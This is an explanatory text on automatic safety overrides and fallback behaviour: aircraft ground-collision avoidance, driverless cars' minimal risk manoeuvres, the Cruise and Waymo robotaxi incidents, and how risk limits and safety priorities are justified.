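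Overriding a learned policy need not reduce a robot's success. In simulations by Fontanari and colleagues, a hopping robot completed more trips when a monitor could switch it to a steadier policy. The monitor tracked the robot's chance of reaching the target before falling. A monitor using their network trained only on falls would have overridden the learned policy at every step.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

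The best-documented override of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes happen when a pilot becomes disoriented, gets distracted, or faints during a hard turn. Warnings help only pilots who can respond to them. Suplisson reports that the rate of these crashes among US military fighters had shown no statistically significant change in 40 years, despite better training and warning systems.

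Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself. In an F-16 fighter, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), or less if the aircraft is too slow for that. This works because fighters climb very well. Slower aircraft climb poorly but can turn tightly, according to the FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for light aircraft. Systems for these slower aircraft therefore choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left and to the right.

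The designers ranked the system's three requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

### One decision from prediction to command

The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details* describes how the light-aircraft version makes a decision. For each of the three recoveries, the system constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started that recovery now, using the aircraft's speed, bank angle and weight, the wind, and other inputs. Each path is a series of points, each with a position, an altitude and a horizontal uncertainty.

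The system then looks up the terrain in a stored database. It draws a circle around each point, with a radius equal to the horizontal uncertainty, and takes the highest ground inside. If a point's horizontal position is uncertain by 300 feet and a crag stands 250 feet to one side, the system treats the crag as directly below the point.

It also requires a vertical buffer of a couple of hundred feet to cover errors in the aircraft's position, the predicted path and the terrain data, as well as the height lost while the computer reacts. The system flags any path that comes closer to the ground than this buffer. The table gives an invented example for an aircraft approaching a ridge, with a buffer of 200 feet. Each figure is the smallest clearance on a recovery that starts at that moment.

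| Time | Straight climb | Climbing left turn | Climbing right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 260 ft | 520 ft | 310 ft |
| 2 s | 180 ft | 420 ft | 250 ft |
| 4 s | 110 ft | 310 ft | 170 ft |
| 6 s | 40 ft | 190 ft | 90 ft |

The system flags the straight climb at two seconds and the right turn at four, but does nothing yet because the pilot can still turn left. At six seconds the left turn also falls below 200 feet, so the system has to act. It selects the left turn because it flagged that path last. In a tie, it usually gives priority to the straight climb, then the left turn.

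The system checks itself before sending the command. It does nothing if the aircraft is landing, or if the sensor that measures the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank) is faulty, because a faulty reading might make it roll the aircraft the wrong way. Otherwise, the controller flies the left turn and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

Waiting until the last escape path reaches the buffer keeps unneeded overrides rare, but the other two paths are already inside it when the recovery starts. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested the same principle with three and five paths by flying a Learjet against simulated terrain. Three paths were enough if all of them included a climb. Trombetta also recommended that the system keep checking the terrain during the recovery.

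### Why avoiding the ground comes last

One reason to rank a safety system's purpose below everything else is that pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, considered excessive unneeded warnings the main limitation of earlier systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on whether it avoided nuisance activations and flew recoveries as they would have.

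A simple calculation illustrates the effect. If a system prevents 98 per cent of crashes when switched on, but half the pilots switch it off, it prevents 49 per cent across the fleet. One that prevents only 90 per cent but stays on in 95 per cent of aircraft prevents 85.5 per cent. (This assumes that the pilots who switch it off are no more or less likely to crash than the others.)

The F-16's designers therefore needed to know how late an automatic recovery had to start to avoid bothering pilots. Suplisson explains that in flight tests in 1997, pilots triggered a recovery at progressively lower altitudes and rated their anxiety each time. Recoveries felt like a nuisance when they began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which they could still clear the ground, so Auto GCAS waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain. An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second would fall 150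 metres in that time. The boundary for large transport aircraft was still unknown when Suplisson wrote, and finding it would take similar tests.

"Do no harm" ranks above both other requirements because an override can cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, draw this lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. They propose judging Auto GCAS by a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes without the system. With it, 20 still happen because the system wasn't designed to prevent them, two happen because the recovery fails, and the system causes three new ones. The risk ratio is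 25/100, or 0.25.

A ratio of 0.25 is a large improvement, but it gives the three new crashes the same weight as any others. LeClair and colleagues argue that creating a danger is worse than failing to remove one, and set separate limits for the two. They also distinguish nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed but was not needed, from erroneous activations, which are caused by a fault such as a mistake in the terrain database.

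| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuisance activation, continuous low flight in mountains | 1 in 10 |
| Failure to clear the ground | 1 in 1,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 |

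The limit on creating a collision risk is 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit on failing to prevent a collision. The requirements work as thresholds, not as a strict lexicographic ranking. Every recovery has some tiny chance of making matters worse, so a system that put "do no harm" strictly first would never act, just as the delivery robot would never leave its parking spot.

### The record in service

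According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force tested Auto GCAS on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries before the F-16 fleet received it, and none failed. With no failures in that many recoveries, the true failure rate in the conditions tested is probably below 0.2 per cent. The system entered service in late 2014 and was on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. The F-35 received it in 2019.

Official counts of the pilots and aircraft saved vary slightly. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. AFRL's later *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of the pilots saved was a student in the Arizona Air National Guard who fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system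 rolled the aircraft upright, and the student woke up during the recovery and pulled harder on the stick.

The ten saves by July 2020 are plausible given the earlier losses. Suplisson lists 17 F-16s lost from 2000 to 2013 in crashes that Auto GCAS could have prevented, or about 1.2 a year, compared with about 1.7 saves a year. The difference may be chance, or some of the pilots might have recovered without help. The FAA VAIL project reports no crashes of this kind among F-16s in more than eight years with the system, but it gives no accident data to support this.

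A count of saves also doesn't show whether the system met the two higher requirements. To judge that, one would need to know how often the system interrupted a pilot who was in control and whether it ever put an aircraft in danger.

### Testing a version for light aircraft

Hook and colleagues measured protection and nuisance activations separately. For the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they tested a system that NASA had developed from its earlier military technology for autonomous aircraft and adapted for small piloted ones. The wider software ranks human safety first, then property damage, then the mission. This ranking doesn't contradict the order for Auto GCAS, which describes how the collision function must behave to keep people safe.

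Hook and colleagues tested the system on a simulated Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, in more than 60,000 random combinations of flight conditions and terrain. The system prevented a crash in 98.45 per cent of cases. Many failures occurred in steep mountains, close to the speed at which the wings stop producing enough lift. The system did best in climbing right turns, at 98.78 per cent, and worst in climbing left turns, at 96.61 per cent. This may be because the predicted path drifted away from the simulated aircraft's true path in left turns, as a separate test found.

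To measure nuisance activations, in which the software takes over unnecessarily, the researchers ran it on recorded position broadcasts from more than 8,000 real Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles, totalling over 3,000 hours. The software would have taken over unnecessarily at least once on 34.05 per cent of flights. This would have happened mostly near airports and often while pilots were practising landings, when an unexpected pull-up could be dangerous.

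That is about 0.9 affected flights per hour of flying, nine times the limit that LeClair and colleagues propose for continuous low flight in mountains, although they didn't write their limits for nuisance activations to cover landing practice. The recordings contained no bank angles, so the researchers had to estimate them, and the calculation left out the wind. Some of the activations may therefore not have happened in a real aircraft.

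LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance activations in real flights with another version of NASA's software, including flights near airports. But they flew for only 61.3 hours. Even if there had been no nuisance activations, that would show only that the rate was below about one in 20 hours. Confirming their limit for cruising flight, one in 1,000 hours, would take around 3,000 hours of flying.

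In most of the simulated activations in the protection tests, the aircraft was still well clear of the ground, so the system could often have activated later. That would reduce nuisance activations, but it would also use up some of the margin that produced the 98.45 per cent result.

### Recovering without predicting a path

Predicting several escape paths takes a lot of computation. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, replace the predictions with a condition on the aircraft's present state. Write b for its height above the buffer, ḃ for the rate at which b changes, and b̈ for its vertical acceleration. The command must satisfy

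b̈ + k₁ · ḃ + k₀ · b ≥ 0

where k₁ and k₀ are positive settings. Take k₁ = 0.4 and k₀ = 0.04 as an illustration. If the aircraft is 1,000 metres above the buffer and descending at 200 metres per second, it must accelerate upwards by at least 0.4 × 200 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 metres per second squared, or about 4 g. At 3,000 metres, the result is −40, so even a steeper dive is allowed. The pilot stays in control until a command would break the condition, much as a learned policy does under a shield.

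With fixed settings, the required pull weakens as the aircraft nears the buffer, whereas a pilot would wait and then pull hard. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore adjust the settings to the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed. They call a recovery nuisance-free if it uses the most control allowed and comes as close to the ground as the buffer permits. To support the "do no harm" requirement, a second filter blocks commands that would stall or overload the aircraft.

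In 850 simulated F-16 dives from random starting conditions, the system avoided the ground in 849, or 99.88 per cent. The true failure rate for such dives could still be as high as 0.56 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The result isn't directly comparable with the 98.45 per cent for the Cessna, which climbs far less well and faced different conditions. The dives also don't measure how often the system would interrupt ordinary flying. Altunkaya and Özkol define a nuisance by the shape of the recovery. The F-16's 1.5-second boundary came from pilots' own ratings, and the FAA study counted activations on routine flights.

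## What to do when no action is acceptable

Auto GCAS returns control of the aircraft to its pilot once the danger has passed. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so when a sensor fails or every plan exceeds the risk limit, it relies on a fallback that its designers prepared. The fallback is nearly always to stop. But other drivers can run into a stopped car, and it can block an ambulance or pin somebody underneath. Designers therefore have to decide where the car should stop, how it should get there and when it may move again.

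### Minimal risk manoeuvres and conditions

A minimal risk condition is the stable state that the car tries to reach. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from the standards body SAE International, which is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that takes the car there, such as braking in its lane or pulling on to the hard shoulder.

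The car should start this manoeuvre when something it needs for driving fails, or when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions it was built for. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 possible reasons, including power failures, lost radio connections, flash ice, roadworks with unusual signals and passengers who interfere with the controls. The list also includes situations the designers never considered. These are the hardest to handle, because the car must first detect that it is in one.

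Brettin and colleagues argue that a car that brakes without examining its surroundings isn't performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, because although it may come to a stable stop, it has made no attempt to minimise the risk. In an earlier study, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions.

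### Stopping in lane, pulling over, limping on or asking for help

A self-driving car can choose a fallback based on how much of the car still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company, used five "degraded states", which it describes in a filing to a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fault that doesn't affect driving | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
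| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

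This ladder never requires a car to do more than it still can. Its drawback is that the most badly damaged car stops in the most exposed place, and the danger there depends on the road.

In an invented example, a car with a damaged sensor has stopped in a motorway lane, and a recovery truck is 20 minutes away. Each minute in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash, compared with 1 in 50,000 on the hard shoulder. Driving to the shoulder carries a risk of 1 in 200 if the car does it alone, or 1 in 500 if a remote operator helps. For simplicity, the car spends 20 minutes on the shoulder no matter when it arrives.

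| Option | Risk in the lane | Risk of moving | Risk on the shoulder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Limp to the shoulder alone | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 0.0054 |
| Wait 1 minute for an operator, then move | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0034 |
| Wait 5 minutes for an operator, then move | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0074 |

Asking for help is the best choice if an operator answers within a minute, but not if the answer takes five. The car therefore needs data on how busy the control room is. On a quiet city street, a minute stopped in the lane might carry only a 1 in 50,000 chance of a crash. Twenty minutes would raise that to 1 in 2,500, but moving with a damaged sensor is much riskier, so the same car should stay where it is.

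Kröger and Brettin reach similar conclusions without numbers. They consider stopping in a motorway lane dangerous enough to justify trying to reach the shoulder or rejoin traffic, but think moving is less urgent on a city street. They also warn that moving can make matters worse, because the operator's connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the sudden movement may confuse drivers who expected the car to stay put.

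### When the safest stop is still too dangerous

A "minimal risk condition" is minimal only in the sense that the car had no safer option. If the risk limit in the motorway example were 0.001, even the best choice would carry more than three times the allowed risk. Both 2026 papers make this point. Brettin and colleagues reserve the term "safe state" for a state without unreasonable risk, and note that a minimal risk condition may not qualify. Kröger and Brettin add that a stop may become more dangerous as the traffic around it changes.

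Whether 0.0034 is too high depends partly on when the limit applies. If this fault occurs on one trip in 10,000, it adds only about 3 in 10 million to the risk of an average trip, which a limit on the whole trip might easily allow. Kröger and Brettin cite an earlier proposal to judge a minimal risk condition by how often vehicles have to use it, how dangerous the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. An operator can therefore make the same stop more acceptable by preventing faults or sending help faster.

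Making a stopped vehicle easier to see also helps. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that US regulators have granted an exemption letting operators of driverless trucks use cab-mounted warning beacons when a truck stops on a highway shoulder.

If none of this is enough, Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting where the car may drive. A car that can handle a stretch of motorway should avoid it if there is nowhere acceptable to stop. This is the same idea as never following a plan without a safe trajectory in reserve, applied to the whole road network. The restriction can make some destinations unreachable.

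Remote help can create a new risk if the connection fails. In an example from Brettin and colleagues, a remote operator is guiding a car through a construction site that it can't handle alone when the connection drops. The car's own system is outside the conditions it was built for, so neither it nor the operator can be relied on to bring the car to a proper stop. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection.

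### Getting moving again

Most research and regulation doesn't cover what happens after the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin examine this stage for privately owned cars. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. In Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvre the car proposes and can approve it. If a car in Switzerland can't move off by itself, only a driver who is physically present may move it.

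These rules work for a car that stopped for heavy rain, once the rain has passed. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a car that still has a fault, or for one that has lost only a backup, such as its second power supply. Someone must then decide whether to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or let it drive only as far as a safer place. In the worst case, the operator has to choose between staying and moving when both carry an unacceptable risk.

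A remote operator is badly placed to decide what a stopped car should do. After a long period with little to do, they have to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly, perhaps while supervising other vehicles. Most of their information comes from the car, whose sensors or software may have caused the stop. Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical to build a machine to remove human error and then give people its hardest decisions, but they expect remote staff to remain necessary while the technology is new.

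They drew decision trees for five of their reasons for stopping in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. In most cases, the car could reach a minimal risk condition safely. In some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or that it wasn't designed for. The trees contain no probabilities, so they show which decisions an operator may face but not how often.

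### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then moved again with her trapped underneath. Cruise filed a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines both timelines. Times in the table are in seconds from when the robotaxi hit her.

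| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian, who is crossing against the signal |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
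| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The robotaxi's software selected a collision response based partly on the type of object and the side of the car that was hit. It could make an emergency stop and stay put after a severe collision, or move out of active traffic, called an "outermost lane stop", after other collisions. The software had lost track of the pedestrian's position and misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it selected the outermost lane stop.

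That mistake alone would not necessarily have made the car move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the place where the car had stopped and looked for another. The car reached 7.7 mph. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person.

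The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement, and one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a fault, so the car finally stopped. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Better recognition of pedestrians wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Exponent found that after a collision, the robotaxi treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to classify her consistently didn't affect its response. The software got her location wrong, and it had no separate requirement to confirm that nobody was under the car before it moved.

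The car gained little by moving at once. In the invented city figures from earlier, half a minute in the lane carried a risk of 0.00001. Moving off immediately avoids that risk, so it is safer only if the chance of injuring somebody under the car is below 1 in 100,000. No designer could justify assuming a chance that low just after a collision that may have involved a pedestrian.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over, having stopped for only a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and should not move until it knows where every pedestrian is, including anyone who may be underneath it. He suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. This is conjecture,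 but it is consistent with the manoeuvre's purpose, which was to clear the lane.

Koopman and Exponent differ more about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely only by requesting full braking by the time she landed in its lane, and thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that the car had detected her standing in the path of the Nissan but had not identified the danger. They agree about the second movement. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

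Cruise paid for both reports and blacked out parts of the technical one, and Koopman recommends assuming that they present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, the basic sequence of events is damaging to Cruise. The company recalled 950 vehicles a month later.

A collision in Santa Monica went differently. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo robotaxi hit a student, who fell and then walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The student had minor injuries. This case was easier because the student had walked clear of the car, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. But the car and the remote agent acted in the order that Koopman recommends.

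### Robotaxis that stopped in the way

Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped sideways across a road in Austin, Texas, and blocked emergency services responding to a mass shooting. A police officer had to move it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026), which relied on other outlets' reports and video footage.

Waymo did not immediately respond to Land Line's questions, and the reason for the stop is unclear. If the car stopped because it had detected flashing lights, it was too cautious, since a short move to the kerb would have cleared the road. If it got stuck in the middle of a turn, the problem was that it could not finish the manoeuvre. Either way, a planner that counts only collisions would have rated the stop as nearly harmless, because the people it endangered were waiting for an ambulance elsewhere.

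California's new rules address this kind of case. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved them on 28 April (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). They implement AB 1777, a state law that applies from July 2026. Local emergency officials can send manufacturers a notice that closes an area to driverless vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Driverless vehicles already in the area must then leave, and others may not enter. A company that breaks the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended.

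Under this rule, stopping is no longer always an adequate fallback. A car inside the closed area would break the rule if it stopped at the first sign of an emergency and waited for instructions. The car must keep a way out or have remote staff who can quickly find one, and the rules set new standards for those staff. The notice may still come too late for a car already in the way when the first ambulance arrives.

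Many cars can also stop at once. In San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power outage and disrupted traffic during the Fourth of July fireworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Each car may have had a sensible reason to wait, such as a dark traffic light. But many cars waiting together can block the streets for everyone else, so the fleet as a whole is too cautious.

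Remote help can fail in the same way. In an invented example, 1,000 cars share 20 operators, and each car needs two minutes of help every five hours. About seven operators are busy at any time, and nobody waits long. If a power cut means 400 cars need help at once, the 20 operators have 800 minutes of work, and the last car waits about 40 minutes. A company that tests its fallback on one car at a time would not find this problem. Kröger and Brettin raise the related problem that a road shoulder may not have room for several of a fleet's vehicles to stop.

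### Robotaxis that pressed on

On freeways, Waymo's cars made the opposite error and repeatedly drove into sections that construction crews had closed. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) covers the first pause and the return to service. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) covers the ban, and Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* covers the latest recall.

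| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides after cars enter closed construction zones |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 robotaxis to correct the problem |
| 29 July | Freeway rides start to resume, beginning in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
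| 11 November | The California DMV bans Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 20 November | Waymo recalls its robotaxis again, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand |

The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering areas with construction workers and equipment. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Both can be true, since a car that passes close to workers at speed is dangerous even if it misses them. The November incidents are more serious because they followed a recall and a pause intended to fix the same fault.

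In practice, the cars gave progress too much priority, but their software didn't necessarily rank a faster trip above a worker's life. According to CBS News, the June recall concerned software that failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. A closure that a car doesn't recognise won't raise its estimate of the risk, so even a strict ranking of safety above the mission would let the car drive on. Nor would the closure trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre.

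The robotaxi on Interstate 280 had more warning. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers hold vehicles back while someone clears a hazard ahead. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how the robotaxi edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and then hesitated. Officers drove into the gap to block the robotaxi, which fell back into line with the other traffic.

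The hesitation suggests that the car detected something unusual but didn't recognize that the road was closed. Waiting with all the other drivers was a good fallback and would have delayed the car by only a few minutes. The car could have done this without identifying the traffic break, by treating police vehicles and a line of stationary traffic as a reason not to overtake.

The choice is harder once a car is inside a construction zone. Stopping may leave it in the path of heavy machinery, and carrying on takes it past more workers. A passenger told CBS News that in May a Waymo sped up while driving through such a zone with police in pursuit, then left the freeway for a residential area. The best time to act is before entering, while the car can still slow down, change lane or take an earlier exit. But the car can't brake for every traffic cone, because an unexpected stop in a freeway lane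 is one of the most dangerous fallbacks.

Waymo has had similar trouble on ordinary streets. CBS News reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. In both cases the cars should have waited or turned back. If a company responded to the Austin incident by making its cars more willing to keep moving, these failures could become more common unless the cars also got better at telling when to keep moving and when to stop.

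### What the crash figures count

Crash data provide some evidence about the risk of stopping. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, examined crashes from 2021 to 2025. When the automated system was driving, the most common crashes were rear-end, angle and sideswipe collisions while the vehicle was stopped or slowing. Vehicles without a safety driver were stationary in 63 per cent of their crashes, compared with 27 per cent for vehicles whose safety driver had not engaged the system.

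This doesn't prove that automated cars get hit more often because they stop more. Suppose that over some distance, human drivers have 27 crashes while stationary and 73 while moving. If an automated system had 27 while stationary and 16 while moving over the same distance, 63 per cent of its crashes would be stationary ones, even though it had fewer than half as many crashes as the human drivers. To measure the danger of stopping, analysts would need the number of crashes per hour spent stationary, for each kind of place where the cars stop.

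Alam, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 970 Californian collision reports from October 2014 to March 2026. The largest class, with 266 reports (27.4 per cent), was rear-end crashes involving a stopped automated vehicle. Their figure is lower than NHTSA's partly because it leaves out other kinds of crash with a stationary vehicle. They extracted the data with a language model, which may have introduced errors. Neither analysis separates a fallback stop from an ordinary stop at a red light.

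Land Line counts 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, up to 19 November, of which 536 involved Waymo. These totals are a limited measure of safety because they don't account for fault or distance driven. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

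Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). These are the company's own figures, and they depend on which human drivers it compares itself with. Even if they are right, they are averages over all its driverless miles. If a car rarely meets closed freeway lanes, it can handle them badly every time without changing the average much, but the workers in those lanes bear all of the extra risk.

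Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described here. The car in Austin delayed an emergency response without any reported collision, and the three cars on Route 101 hit nobody. To detect such failures, a regulator would have to count blocked emergency vehicles and entries into closed areas, and measure how long stranded cars stay in traffic lanes.

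## Justifying the order of priorities and the acceptable level of risk

A robotaxi can hold up an ambulance by stopping in the road or endanger a road crew by continuing. Any priorities a developer chooses will leave some people worse off than other priorities would have. The developer has to justify both ranking safety above the mission and the amount of risk the vehicle may take to complete it. These need separate justifications because two companies can both put safety first while one accepts a thousand times as many injuries per trip as the other.

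### Why safety comes before the mission

The main reason for a delivery robot to put pedestrians' safety ahead of punctual delivery is that a refund can make up for a late parcel but not for a broken spine. The customer also chose to order the parcel and benefits from the trip, which is usually not true of a pedestrian the robot hits.

Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, point out that people rarely blame a human driver for a wrong decision in an emergency, unless the driver was negligent. Developers make the same decision long before the emergency, with time to think, so the public may expect better of them.

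These arguments support putting safety first until the risk is low enough for mission progress to be considered. They don't justify giving safety absolute priority, under which the delivery robot would never leave its parking spot. Deciding what is low enough requires a risk acceptance criterion, the standard a regulator, developer or society uses to judge whether a level of risk is tolerable.

### Risk per trip, per hour or per person

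A limit on risk means little without its unit. On the long route, the delivery robot has a 0.002 chance of hurting someone on each trip, which may sound small. Over 200 independent trips, the chance of at least one injury is

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ = 0.33.

A robot that makes seven deliveries a day therefore has about a one-in-three chance of hurting someone each month. A fleet of 200 robots runs the same risk each time all of them make one delivery.

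Changing the unit can also make a robot look safer. The long route takes 25 minutes, so its risk is 0.0048 per hour. If the operator leaves the robot switched on in a locked depot for 25 minutes after each trip, the hourly figure halves without preventing any injuries. A limit per kilometre has a similar flaw, because extra distance on empty roads lowers the risk per kilometre.

Limits set in these units don't protect a person who lives on the robots' busiest street, because they don't measure the chance that any of the robots will injure her this year. A developer can protect her by requiring the robots to meet three risk limits: one per trip, one per year for the whole fleet, and one per year for the most exposed person.

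### As low as reasonably practicable

The British ALARP principle requires an operator to keep reducing risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the safety benefit warrants. The tolerable level of risk isn't fixed and falls as safety technology gets cheaper, so a developer can't meet a target once and then stop. But a vehicle may still be very dangerous when the next improvement becomes too expensive. The principle therefore needs a separate upper limit on risk, which has to be justified on other grounds.

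ALARP also doesn't specify whose risk to reduce. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a fleet's robots injure ten people a year in traffic and trip another four while parked, and the operator can afford to prevent six injuries. Under what Menon and Alexander call "fairness in improvement", the operator reduces both risks by the same amount, leaving seven injuries in traffic and one from tripping. Under "fairness in outcome", it brings both risks to the same level, leaving four of each. Both approaches leave eight injuries a year, but they differ in who is injured. Menon and Alexander expect most systems to need a mixture of such approaches.

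They also note that ALARP doesn't count benefits outside safety. An operator may refuse a new safety measure because it would reduce deliveries too much, but it can't justify making the robot more dangerous by improving data security. This distinction is hard to defend in every case, since refusing a measure and removing one can leave the robot equally dangerous.

### No worse than a human driver

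Another criterion compares the machine with the people it replaces. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving called for a "positive risk balance" in 2017, meaning that automated driving should carry less risk than human driving. Whether a system meets this criterion can depend on which drivers it is compared with. If average drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and careful, sober ones have 60, a system with 80 is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful, sober one.

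In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) compare 1,000 imaginary automated vans in Berlin with human drivers. Each van runs 22 hours a day and has three near misses a year with pedestrians at crossings. They assume that one in 3,000 of these becomes a fatal collision, so the fleet kills one person a year at crossings, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving. For human drivers, they use accident records with one such death in Berlin from 2006 to 2011, which gives 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The vans are about 270 times as dangerous, so they fail the comparison.

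Salem and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, not a valid estimate. A slip in their paper shows how easily the result can change. The paper gives Berlin's annual mileage as 8.623 million kilometres, but the calculation works only with 8.623 billion. With the printed figure, human drivers would cause 4.64 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the vans would pass.

One death in six years is also weak evidence of the true human rate, which could plausibly be five times as high, although the vans would still fail by a wide margin. It would be hard to prove that even a much better fleet met the criterion. For 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 vans would have to run for about 800 years without killing anyone at a crossing.

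The result also covers only one hazard. A fleet could do worse than human drivers at crossings and still kill fewer people overall. Menon and Alexander describe the opposite problem, where a lower total hides a shift in who gets hurt. In their example, an automated car has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid a crash. Small pedestrians then bear a larger share of the risk, and perhaps more risk than before.

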